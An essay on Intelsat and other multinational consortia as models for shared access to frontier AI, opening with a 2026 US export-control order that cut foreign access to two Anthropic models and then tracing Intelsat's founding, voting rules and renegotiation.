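# Intelsat and other multinational consortia as models for shared access to AI

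## The problem of depending on another state's AI

The United States and its allies created the satellite system Intelsat in 1964 as a consortium, a body that several states or their companies own jointly to build and run something none of them would build alone. An American company ran it, and the United States held most of the votes. Other consortia followed in satellite navigation, uranium enrichment and bank messaging. Some researchers now propose an Intelsat for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and others a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together near Geneva. Both proposals respond to the same problem, which is that American companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and people elsewhere can use them only while the US government allows it.

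### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped permitting foreign access to an American AI model for almost three weeks. Two months earlier Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had given about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use the same skill, so the company kept the model off general sale and let defenders search their own code first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South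 Korea among the countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before the announcement that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access.

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models that share one underlying system. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with heavy safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

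Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, effective immediately, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

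Lutnick was using export control, the legal power to forbid or license the supply of a product or service to foreigners. He relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence where an export risks reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but this one covered all foreigners, wherever they were, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations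 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

Lawyers doubted that the power extended this far. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating that exchange as an export "a considerable stretch". The department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as falling outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department asking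 for its factual basis (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), and on 23 June an American customer with staff in Canada sued. Users abroad still had no access in the meantime, because Anthropic had complied within hours, on pain of criminal and civil penalties, and the models stayed off during the dispute.

Lutnick justified the ban by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why that risk required a worldwide ban, as Bloomberg's reporters also noted in a story carried by News Times (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around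 Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it uncovered minor, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model Anthropic later tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration attack that had alarmed officials. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of the case against its own product, but if the result holds, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese company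 was already offering them.

Some observers suspected that the June order continued a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. If they were right, users in Toronto and Tokyo lost a tool because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

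Access returned in stages, starting with US institutions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 of them, allowing them and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach partners abroad. An EU spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

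The June order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American firms, Dragos and Cisco, told reporters they still had the preview. ENISA had been invited to the same programme but learned that access was no longer possible, Techzine reported. Anthropic did not explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a company facing criminal penalties will withdraw more access than an order requires, and that foreigners will be the ones who lose it.

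Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, whose government had gained access to Mythos only that month, took the episode as a warning. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept such "overreliance" and fail to diversify (Fortune, 2026).

### Dependence, and three things a state may want

A user depends on another state for a supply if being cut off would seriously harm the user and the user has no adequate substitute. A country that buys all its bananas from one neighbour does not depend on that neighbour in this sense, because it could buy them elsewhere or go without.

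By that test, few of Fable 5's customers were dependent in June. The model had been on sale for three days, and those who lost it on Friday night went back to the tools they had used on Monday. Organisations that guard critical software were closer to dependence. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so no substitute would have matched it. The harm in June was therefore modest, but the government showed considerable power. It cut off allies as well as rivals within hours, against the wishes of a seller that had tested the product with that same government before launch. No contract with Anthropic would have protected a foreign buyer, because the government made the decision to stop supply.

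The harm from a future cut-off depends on the gap between the best models and the ones that anyone can get. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this gap the "frontier premium". Losing the leading model is a nuisance when the gap is small, but when it is large, a ministry or a bank without that model may be unable to defend itself against someone who has it.

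A state that wants to stop depending on another state's AI may have any of three goals, which people who argue about "sovereign AI" often conflate.

Access means being able to use the technology, and it is the easiest of the three to grant or withdraw. ENISA has had access to Mythos 5 since September, and every Fable 5 customer in Lyon or Osaka had access to that model between 9 and 12 June.

Control means a say in how the technology is used, including who else may use it and on what conditions. During the June talks, only the US government and Anthropic had that kind of say, and they bargained almost daily while allied governments waited for the outcome. American officials had also complained that some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. A government that has access but no control has no part in weighing such a complaint.

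Capability means being able to build the technology. For a frontier model, this takes researchers, data, engineering experience and compute (the specialised chips, and time on them, needed to train and run AI models). Capability is by far the most expensive of the three, and the only one that another government cannot withdraw simply by giving notice, although it can try to withhold the chips.

A state can have one of these without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute had privileged access to Fable 5, helping to test its safeguards before launch, yet the order of 12 June made no exception for British nationals. A state could likewise hold votes over a system whose engineers all work abroad, and so have control without knowing how to build another. Having a copy of the model weights falls in between. Whoever holds the weights and enough compute can run the model, and nobody overseas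 can switch that copy off. But the holder may be unable to make the next version, and at the present pace of development the copy will soon be outdated. Anthropic's foreign customers did not have even a copy. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights stay on the company's servers, and customers have only a connection to them.

### Why joint ownership looks like a remedy

Each member of a consortium pays part of the capital, called its investment share, which often also determines its votes. The owners appoint an organisation, the manager, to run the system from day to day. As owners, members have a right to use the system, whereas an ordinary customer can use it only while the seller is willing and free to sell.

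Co-ownership is attractive partly because few states could pay for a frontier model alone. Winter-Levy finds that governments and analysts already recommend pooling funds, among other strategies. Co-ownership also gives the leading state, the one whose government or companies are ahead in the technology, more reason not to cut others off. It loses a sale if it cuts off a customer, but cutting off a co-owner breaks an agreement with all the owners and puts at risk their capital and their willingness to join the next venture. Owners also sit on the board, so they may see a restriction coming and have time to object, whereas Anthropic's customers found out when the models became unavailable.

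Joint ownership has a particular appeal for a rival. Suppose the United States promised China permanent access to its best models. China would have good reason to discount the promise, since the United States could easily make it and later break it. Winter-Levy expects American restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up and the models gain stronger military uses, so the promise would be least reliable when China most needed it. China also could not easily tell whether it was getting the same model as everyone else. Joint ownership would give the rival votes, staff inside the organisation, access to the accounts, and perhaps equipment on its own territory. The rival would then rely less on goodwill, because it would already hold part of what the other side might later want to take away.

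Anything that makes the pledge more believable to the rival also makes it harder to keep the technology from the rival's armed forces. Lutnick said the purpose of the June order was to keep these models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and a leading state may decide that being believed is not worth that risk. Smaller members have a different reason for caution, because a share is a legal claim, and a government willing to override a company's contracts may one day override a treaty as well, though doing so would harm it more. The protection a share gives therefore depends on its terms and on the physical arrangements behind them. Both can be examined by asking five questions of any consortium, whether it deals in satellites, uranium or AI.

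1. Who has the votes? Where votes follow investment shares, the largest member may be able to outvote all the others together. A supermajority, a voting threshold above one half, can force it to win some support, so it matters what each member can block as well as what it can pass.

2. Who runs the system? The manager's engineers know how the system works, choose many of its suppliers and draft the options on which the owners vote. A member whose nationals do none of that work may have a say on paper and still learn nothing about building a system of its own.

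3. On whose soil and under whose law does it stand? The host state is the state on whose territory a shared plant, data centre or headquarters stands, and whose law applies there. Its ministries and courts may be able to give the manager orders that the other owners never agreed to.

4. Who supplies the parts it cannot do without? A consortium can own its whole system and still buy the rockets, chips or software from a single country. If that country can refuse an export licence, the members may have swapped dependence on a service for dependence on a component.

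5. Can a member leave with something that works? One departing member might take only its money back, while another takes a working plant, trained staff or, in the case of AI, the model weights and enough compute to run them. This affects members who stay, too, because a threat to leave carries little weight when the others know that the member would walk out with nothing it could use.

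## How Intelsat was founded under American control

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system by itself. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks with European governments in Rome, noted that no other country had developed and launched such a satellite. European states were several years from having a rocket that could launch one, and much further from a competitive system. The United States could also fund the system alone. The American company that was to hold the US share raised $200 million by selling stock in 1964, as much as negotiators estimated the whole system would cost.

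Some officials in Washington thought the United States should build and own the satellites and let other countries use them. William Gilbert Carter, who for about a year was the only State Department official working full time on space communications, described this view in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985). That arrangement would have given other countries access without control. The government decided to share ownership instead, before consulting any of the countries it meant to share with.

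### Why Washington wanted partners

The main reason was rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that wants AI planners to consider Intelsat's example. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide satellite communications system. A moon landing would take most of a decade, but the Americans were already ahead in communications satellites. Carter said the aim was to use that lead in a way that "gets us some credit around the world". A network open to foreign owners would earn more credit than an American monopoly.

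The United States expected much of the credit to come from developing countries. According to Forethought, it hoped to keep those countries from turning communist, spread American culture, and loosen their economic ties to the former colonial powers. Carter recalled that telephone calls between north and south went through Paris or London, and that the French and British wanted to keep it that way for the revenue and the commercial intelligence. A country with its own ground station could make international calls by satellite without going through either city.

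Whether poor countries could afford a ground station depended on the satellites' orbit. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had built the experimental Telstar satellite at its own expense and wanted a fleet of similar ones at medium altitude. Satellites at that height move across the sky, so a station needs one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to catch the next as it rises, and preferably a spare. Carter, who had come from the US foreign aid agency, concluded that no developing country had enough telephone traffic to justify the expense. He called AT&T's plan "a cable in the sky", useful only on busy routes between rich countries.

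The alternative was a satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth. The satellite stays over the same spot, so a ground station needs only one antenna pointed in a fixed direction, and three satellites can serve most of the world. AT&T objected that a signal would take about a quarter of a second to go up and come down, a delay it said callers would not accept.

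In the autumn of 1963, the American delegation to a radio conference in Geneva let the other delegates try an experimental satellite for themselves. For a week they could use it to telephone their ambassadors at the United Nations in New York. Hughes Aircraft had built the satellite for NASA, the US space agency. Carter called it Syncom 1, but it must have been Syncom 2. Pelton, who worked for the American company in the 1960s, reports in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Syncom 1 failed after launch.

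Carter believed that this demonstration decided the matter, but he probably gave it too much weight. Months later, in a February 1964 paper, the State Department still left the choice of orbit open until September 1965. Leonard Jaffe of NASA told the COMSAT History Project that the company had raised its capital on the assumption that it would need 40 or 50 low-orbit satellites. But officials did fear that AT&T, left to itself, would serve only the countries that already had good telephone service, and Forethought counts that fear among the three main reasons for a shared system.

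There was also a commercial reason. Foreign governments' telephone services owned the other end of nearly every international call, and those governments would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Carter thought the system could not have covered its costs without European traffic. The United States could therefore launch the satellites alone but needed foreign cooperation to run a business with them, which gave the Europeans some bargaining power before they owned any part of the system.

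### COMSAT, a private company under government supervision

*An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) describes three bills that Congress considered in 1962 for organising the American side. One would have given the satellites to the carriers, the companies that already ran international telephone and telegraph lines. Another, backed by Senator Estes Kefauver, would have kept them in public ownership. Its supporters argued that taxpayers had paid for the research and that AT&T would dominate any private owner. President Kennedy's bill was a compromise between the two. Kefauver's side filibustered in the Senate but lost, and Kennedy signed the law on 31 August.

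The US Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a new company, soon known as COMSAT (the Communications Satellite Corporation), to be run for profit and not as a government agency. Communications carriers could buy half the shares and the public the other half, at an initial price of no more than $100 each. Of the 15 directors, the carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill the carriers' seats by itself. Foreigners could own up to a fifth of the publicly held shares, but every director and officer had to be an American citizen.

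The government kept strong control over COMSAT, although it was a private company. The president was to supervise its dealings with foreign governments to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, approved the technical design of the system and any new issue of shares. If the secretary of state advised that a link to a particular country was in the national interest, the commission had to start proceedings to require it. COMSAT bought its launches from NASA, and Congress reserved the right to change the law at any time.

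Officials used their hold over COMSAT in the summer of 1964, when its chairman, Leo Welch, announced that he would send nobody to a drafting session in London unless his own man led the American delegation. The company was about to sell its shares, and officials had to comment on the prospectus. According to Carter, he and two colleagues wrote in their comment that COMSAT was refusing to continue the talks and that there was now no prospect of any international agreement. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and after a long pause he gave in.

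European governments were about to accept Comsat as the manager of a system they would partly own. Comsat had obligations to its shareholders, who expected a profit, and to the US government, which could tell it what to do abroad, but neither obligation extended to the system's other owners.

### The negotiations of 1962 to 1964

When Congress passed the Act, nobody in Washington had a plan for the international side. One group in the State Department wanted to submit the design to a body like the United Nations, where each country would have a vote. Carter's bureau opposed this, expecting years of debate without agreement. The Soviet Union could also count on a fair number of votes there. The bureau's view prevailed, and the Americans chose partners whose telephone traffic the system needed to be viable, starting with Western Europe and Canada. Poor countries could join later on terms that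 others had written.

The larger European states also had reasons to favor weighting votes by traffic. It would give them far more than one vote each, and the British took as their model the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend on how much money members contribute (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

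Britain and Canada asked for talks within weeks of the Act, and the three governments met in Washington at the end of October 1962. Carter worried that the rest of Europe would suspect a special arrangement, so he spent part of November touring European capitals. Philip Graham, COMSAT's first chairman, wrote to ask the secretary of state why an official was touring Europe to discuss his company. Graham wanted a separate deal with each country's telephone administration, as carriers had always done for their cables.

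Separate deals would have favoured the Americans, because each European administration would have negotiated alone with COMSAT, with no satellite or rocket of its own and knowing that its neighbours might settle first. European ministries recognised this, and by early 1964 they had formed a conference of 22 governments with a single spokesman, the Italian diplomat Ortona.

COMSAT tried once more to divide the Europeans. In March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, wrote to Ortona, as COMSAT wished, proposing informal talks with individual countries. Ortona answered that the Europeans were "determined to negotiate in common". An internal note from that month, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, reported that COMSAT's insistence had irritated them. A British official had told the Americans that Britain and France agreed on every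 point and were leading the rest. The Americans gave way and sent a delegation to Europe in April.

According to Forethought, the Europeans considered threatening to build a system of their own but realised that their technology was not good enough. They could still refuse to take part, and the Americans had to allow for that. That spring the Pentagon and COMSAT were planning to reserve half the satellites' capacity for the US government, mainly its armed forces. Sweden and Austria said flatly that they could not join such a system, and the European conference called the plan a "political non-starter". Documents in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, James O'Connell, warned him that American talk of a peaceful global system would look hypocritical if the military used half of it. The military eventually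 built separate satellites.

Canada had taken part in the talks from the start, and its cabinet had decided in August 1963 to support the American effort. The Americans sounded out Australia and Japan together in Tokyo in early 1964. All three countries had significant transoceanic traffic. They also gave the Americans partners outside the European bloc, which mattered a good deal once voting became an issue.

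The Soviet Union was also invited, but cautiously. Chayes advised holding talks with the Soviets in June 1964, when he expected the deal with Europe to be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". At the meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates questioned an American majority based on telephone traffic, with little account taken of television. They also objected that members could set the entry terms for countries that joined later. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union did not join, and Intelsat began as a consortium of the leading state and friendly countries.

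The hardest point for the Europeans was how long American leadership would last. Their industries hoped to catch up, and some governments were already thinking about a European rocket. Carter recalled a fear of "perpetual domination by US technology". The Americans therefore offered to call the arrangements interim. Europe would accept COMSAT as manager for now and bargain again in a few years, when it expected to be stronger. The State Department had predicted in a February paper that Europe might demand guarantees about the final organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the first system. It also noted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years.

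The Americans made this concession mainly because they were in a hurry. COMSAT also thought that if it ran the system well, the members would want to keep it. Each side could reasonably expect to gain from waiting five years. But COMSAT refused one European request, for a regular meeting at which every country would have an equal voice. Carter came to think that such a meeting would have let countries air their frustrations and made the later negotiations easier.

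### What the interim agreements said

The negotiators wrote two linked agreements, which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first. The second, the Special Agreement, was for the organisations that would pay for and operate the system, such as the post offices in Britain and Germany, a company in Japan and COMSAT in the United States. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains the full text of both.

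The members owned the satellites and their control equipment jointly, in proportion to what each had paid. The treaty called each member's share of the investment a quota, which determined both how much the member owed and how many votes it had. COMSAT owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. Each country owned and ran its own ground stations, but a station needed the consortium's approval before it could connect.

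A governing committee made the decisions. A member with a share of at least 1.5 percent had its own seat, and smaller members could share a seat if their combined shares reached that figure. Nine members qualified alone at the start: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Australia, Italy, Japan and Switzerland. A small country that found no partners could not vote, even though it had paid for its share.

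COMSAT managed Intelsat under the committee's general policies. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the system. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000 and every launch programme. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve each nominee. Nearly everything the committee voted on was therefore a proposal from COMSAT, an American company.

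COMSAT and the State Department had both insisted that Intelsat award contracts for the best equipment at the best price. Intelsat was to distribute work among members' countries roughly in proportion to their shares only if bids were equal in quality, price and delivery time. European firms that had never built a satellite were seldom likely to match bids from American firms with experience building them. Choosing the best bid helped keep costs down but did little to create a European industry.

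The clause on inventions was more generous, though less so than Forethought suggests when it lists free access to all inventions and technical data among the benefits of membership. Contractors had to disclose what they invented with the consortium's money, and any firm in a member country could use those inventions without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for the consortium's own system. A French company could use them to bid for the next Intelsat satellite but had no free right to use them for a French one. The clause did not cover rockets, or contracts that COMSAT had signed before August 1964, for which COMSAT promised only its best efforts.

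A government could leave on three months' notice. It then had to pay what it owed, plus its part of the future cost of contracts already signed, and the remaining members took over its share. The agreement did not entitle it to a refund, a satellite or continued use of the network. It could recover something only by finding another country to take its place, with the committee's approval. These terms made it unlikely that a member's threat to leave would worry the others.

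The interim agreements set a timetable for renegotiation. The committee had to report by 1 January 1969 on what should follow them, including whether to set up a permanent organisation with an international staff. The US government would then call a conference within three months, and the parties would try to have the definitive agreements in force by 1 January 1970. If they failed, the interim agreements would continue, which favoured the United States because it would lose nothing from a delay.

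### Who could outvote whom

The United States began with 61.0 percent of the vote, according to the annex to the Special Agreement. Forethought gives 60.1 percent, but the annex's 19 shares add up to exactly 100 only with 61.0. Forethought also says that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent, which would not be true if it had started at 60.1.

The shares were based on forecasts of telephone traffic. According to Forethought, the forecasts included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls from the American mainland to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the US share.

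New members could together take at most 17 percent, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share of 61 percent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83), unless COMSAT chose not to pay for later expansion.

| Members | Share in 1964 (%) | Part of $200 million | Share if newcomers took 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122 million | 50.6 |
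| Western Europe, with the Vatican | 30.5 | $61 million | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | $17 million | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If that failed, an ordinary decision needed a simple majority, which COMSAT had alone. For 14 kinds of decision, the treaty required a supermajority in which the votes in favour exceeded the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 points. At the start, COMSAT had 61 points, so these decisions needed at least 73.5. They included the type of satellite, the main budget lines, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system, the terms for new members and COMSAT's fee as manager.

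The other members could not pass anything against the United States, because together they had only 39 votes to its 61. They also could not act if the Americans stayed away, because a quorum required members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by 8.5.

The United States could not pass a listed decision alone either. Its allies outside Europe, Canada (3.75 points), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0), could add 8.5 points, but it needed another four, which only Europeans had in 1964. A united Europe could therefore block any of the 14 kinds of decision. But Britain (8.4 points), France (6.1) or Germany (6.1) could each break the block by siding with the Americans and their three allies, and so could Italy and Switzerland together, with 4.2.

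On some matters, the block lasted only sixty days. If the committee had not agreed by then, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. This rule covered the type of satellite for the first global system, as well as budgets, contracts and launches in the first two phases of the programme. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without any European votes. The match does not look like a coincidence. Britain had 8.4 points, a tenth of a point too few to supply the margin by itself.

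So Europe could delay the choice of the first satellites and their manufacturers, but could not prevent it. The margin stayed at 12.5 for decisions on the price of using the system and on COMSAT's fee, so a united Europe could veto them.

New members gradually changed the balance of votes. The first one to join took the three friends slightly below 8.5 points, so the Americans needed one more small ally. Europe stood to lose more, because once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, they and the three friends could supply all 12.5 points. If they all sided with Washington, even a united Europe could not veto a decision. Newcomers had no duty to do that, and some might have preferred to vote with Europe.

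In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. This may show that the members got on well, but they could also predict the result of a vote from the figures above, and governments often prefer to avoid votes they expect to lose.

### From Early Bird to global coverage

The partners inherited their satellite from COMSAT, which had already ordered an improved version of Syncom from Hughes. The Special Agreement bound the members to honour contracts signed before August 1964. The satellite, called Early Bird, was launched in 1965 and became the consortium's first in regular use. Pelton writes that it could carry 240 telephone conversations or one black-and-white television channel. It stayed over one spot on the equator, so the members ended up with the kind of orbit that suited small countries.

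Those countries were joining quickly. The 1964 annex had listed only Western European states, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By the time the treaty closed for signature in February 1965, 26 more governments had signed it, including India, Brazil, Algeria and Indonesia. Nigeria and Pakistan acceded later that year.

The treaty set a target of basic global coverage in late 1967, but Intelsat reached every inhabited continent only in 1969, in time for television viewers around the world to watch the moon landing. Despite the delay, the United States had got most of what it wanted from sharing the system. A global network was working five years after the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union had no rival international system in service.

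The other members had a service that none of them could have built, and some say over its price. But they depended on American rockets to keep it going and an American company to run it. Abbott Washburn, who later negotiated for the United States, told the COMSAT History Project that for its first six years or so the organisation was "very much a creature of the United States". By 1969 many members were criticising it in much the same terms, and the date for renegotiation had arrived.

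## Members' resentment and the new agreement of 1971

By 1969 few members doubted that Intelsat worked, but members objected to COMSAT, which was Intelsat's manager, its largest owner, the representative of the United States and a for-profit company. The US government could tell COMSAT how to vote. Before the renegotiation, one official recommended instructing it to oppose a plan to allow regional satellites without Intelsat's approval. A member who thought COMSAT had put one of its other interests ahead of Intelsat's could complain only to a committee in which COMSAT had the majority.

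### Who got the contracts

The members' most easily measured complaint was about where Intelsat spent its money. By the early 1970s the United States had contributed 52 percent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 percent of its spending. The other members had contributed 48 percent, but their industries received only 8 percent of the spending, a sixth of what they would have received if spending had matched ownership.

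Intelsat's rule of buying the best bid nearly always favoured American firms, because Hughes, RCA and AT&T's Bell Laboratories had started early and could draw on earlier NASA studies. COMSAT also preferred to do research in its own laboratories, and outside contractors received only 13 percent of the research money in 1968. Their share rose to 50 percent by 1972 only because other members pressed for it.

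European governments minded this most, because they wanted an industry as well as a telephone service. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of internal American papers written before the renegotiation, noted that several Western European countries hoped to use Intelsat to sustain their aerospace firms. France submitted a paper on procurement to the conference in March 1969, according to the *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Another paper in the same collection proposed a technical assistance fund. Every manufacturer supplying Intelsat would pay a fixed percentage of the value of its deliveries into the fund, and a committee would distribute the help according to each country's level of development.

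Poor countries had little industry to protect, and their main grievance was that other members could ignore them. Thirteen Arab countries had to combine their shares to qualify for one seat on the governing committee, and some members had no representative at all. Small countries had also pressed for a larger minimum share than their traffic justified, so that their membership would be more than token. From 1966 the committee regularly admitted them with a share of 0.05 percent.

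COMSAT's defenders pointed to Intelsat's results. The American proposal of October 1967, reprinted in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, argued that members should judge Intelsat largely by whether it provided a good service at low cost, and that it had succeeded by this standard. The proposal said Intelsat had developed an advanced technology quickly and run it in a businesslike way. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) includes the further defence that the contracts COMSAT signed on the members' behalf had worked well, from the lease of tracking stations in Italy and Australia to the order for the Intelsat IV satellites. COMSAT could also point out that the committee usually decided unanimously.

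Cost was the strongest argument for buying from the cheapest supplier. European planners themselves expected their rockets to cost about twice as much as American ones, so distributing the work more evenly would have raised the price of every call. A country such as Nigeria, which would win no satellite contracts under either rule, was better off with the cheapest supplier. But lowest-cost buying also meant that the Europeans helped pay for the experience that kept American firms ahead.

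### Symphonie, and the price of an American launch

France and West Germany decided to get some of that experience themselves. In 1967 they merged two national projects into one, called Symphonie. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a pair of satellites in fixed positions above the equator, with ground stations, to carry television, radio, telephone calls, telex and data. The project's backers expected it to put French and German firms first in line when Europe ordered a working system. They also hoped it would strengthen Europe's position in the coming Intelsat talks and show whether the United States would launch a satellite that might compete with its own.

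American policy on that point was already strict. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against giving other countries help that would significantly encourage them to develop their own communications satellites. Recipients of any help had to promise in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules. A softer version from July 1967, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), opened with a commitment to international cooperation in space but still let officials refuse technology or a launch if the satellite would be used in a way inconsistent with a single global system. The restriction also covered experimental satellites, and officials did not have to accept the applicant's account of what a satellite was for. The government enforced the policy partly through export licences from the Commerce Department, which stopped foreign access to Anthropic's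 models in 2026.

In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA for two launches. NASA replied that October that it would provide them for a fee if both sides agreed that the project was experimental. It also expected any later working system to comply with Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch anything that would earn money, though NASA had offered to launch the two satellites they were building. But it had promised nothing about later ones, and without those there was little commercial reason to build the first two.

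France and West Germany chose a European rocket instead, although it was less certain and more expensive. Europa II was built by the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), a consortium that several European governments had set up in the early 1960s around a cancelled British missile. The rocket failed on launch in November 1971, and its owners abandoned it in April 1973. The French and Germans now had satellites but no rocket, so they approached both superpowers. The Soviet Union was willing but could not launch before 1976. The Americans could launch sooner. In an agreement of June 1974, France and West Germany accepted much the same conditions they had disliked six years earlier. Symphonie would be an experiment, and if it ever became a working service, they would abide by Intelsat's decisions. American rockets put the two satellites into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

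### The negotiations of 1967 to 1971

In an early proposal, in October 1967, the United States offered to cap any one member's vote at 50 percent and to create an annual assembly of all the members. The proposal would base shares on each member's actual use of the satellites instead of the 1964 forecasts, which could not have accounted for countries that had no modern telephone links until the satellites arrived. COMSAT would remain manager.

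The members could in theory replace COMSAT, but the voting rules made this very hard. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes in the governing body. The Americans expected to hold more than a third for at least three to five years, so COMSAT could have vetoed its own dismissal. If COMSAT lost that vote, the change would still need approval in the assembly from members holding two-thirds of the shares.

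The Europeans replied a year later through their joint satellite conference (CETS). They wanted an assembly of states as the supreme body, and a narrower gap between the largest and smallest votes. They also asked that no group of up to three of the largest members be able to "prevent or impose a decision" by weight of votes. Beyond that they disagreed. France, with some support from Belgium, opposed a single global system. Most of the others wanted one and resented the French position, but were reluctant to say so openly.

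Among the other members, Canada proposed that the assembly appoint the manager and choose the governing body every two years. Britain wanted the assembly to fill some of that body's seats so that all regions were represented. Australia proposed a separate conference of governments alongside an assembly of the members. Several countries asked for an international secretariat to handle management, while France at one point suggested leaving the technical work to COMSAT and giving policy and finance to a secretariat.

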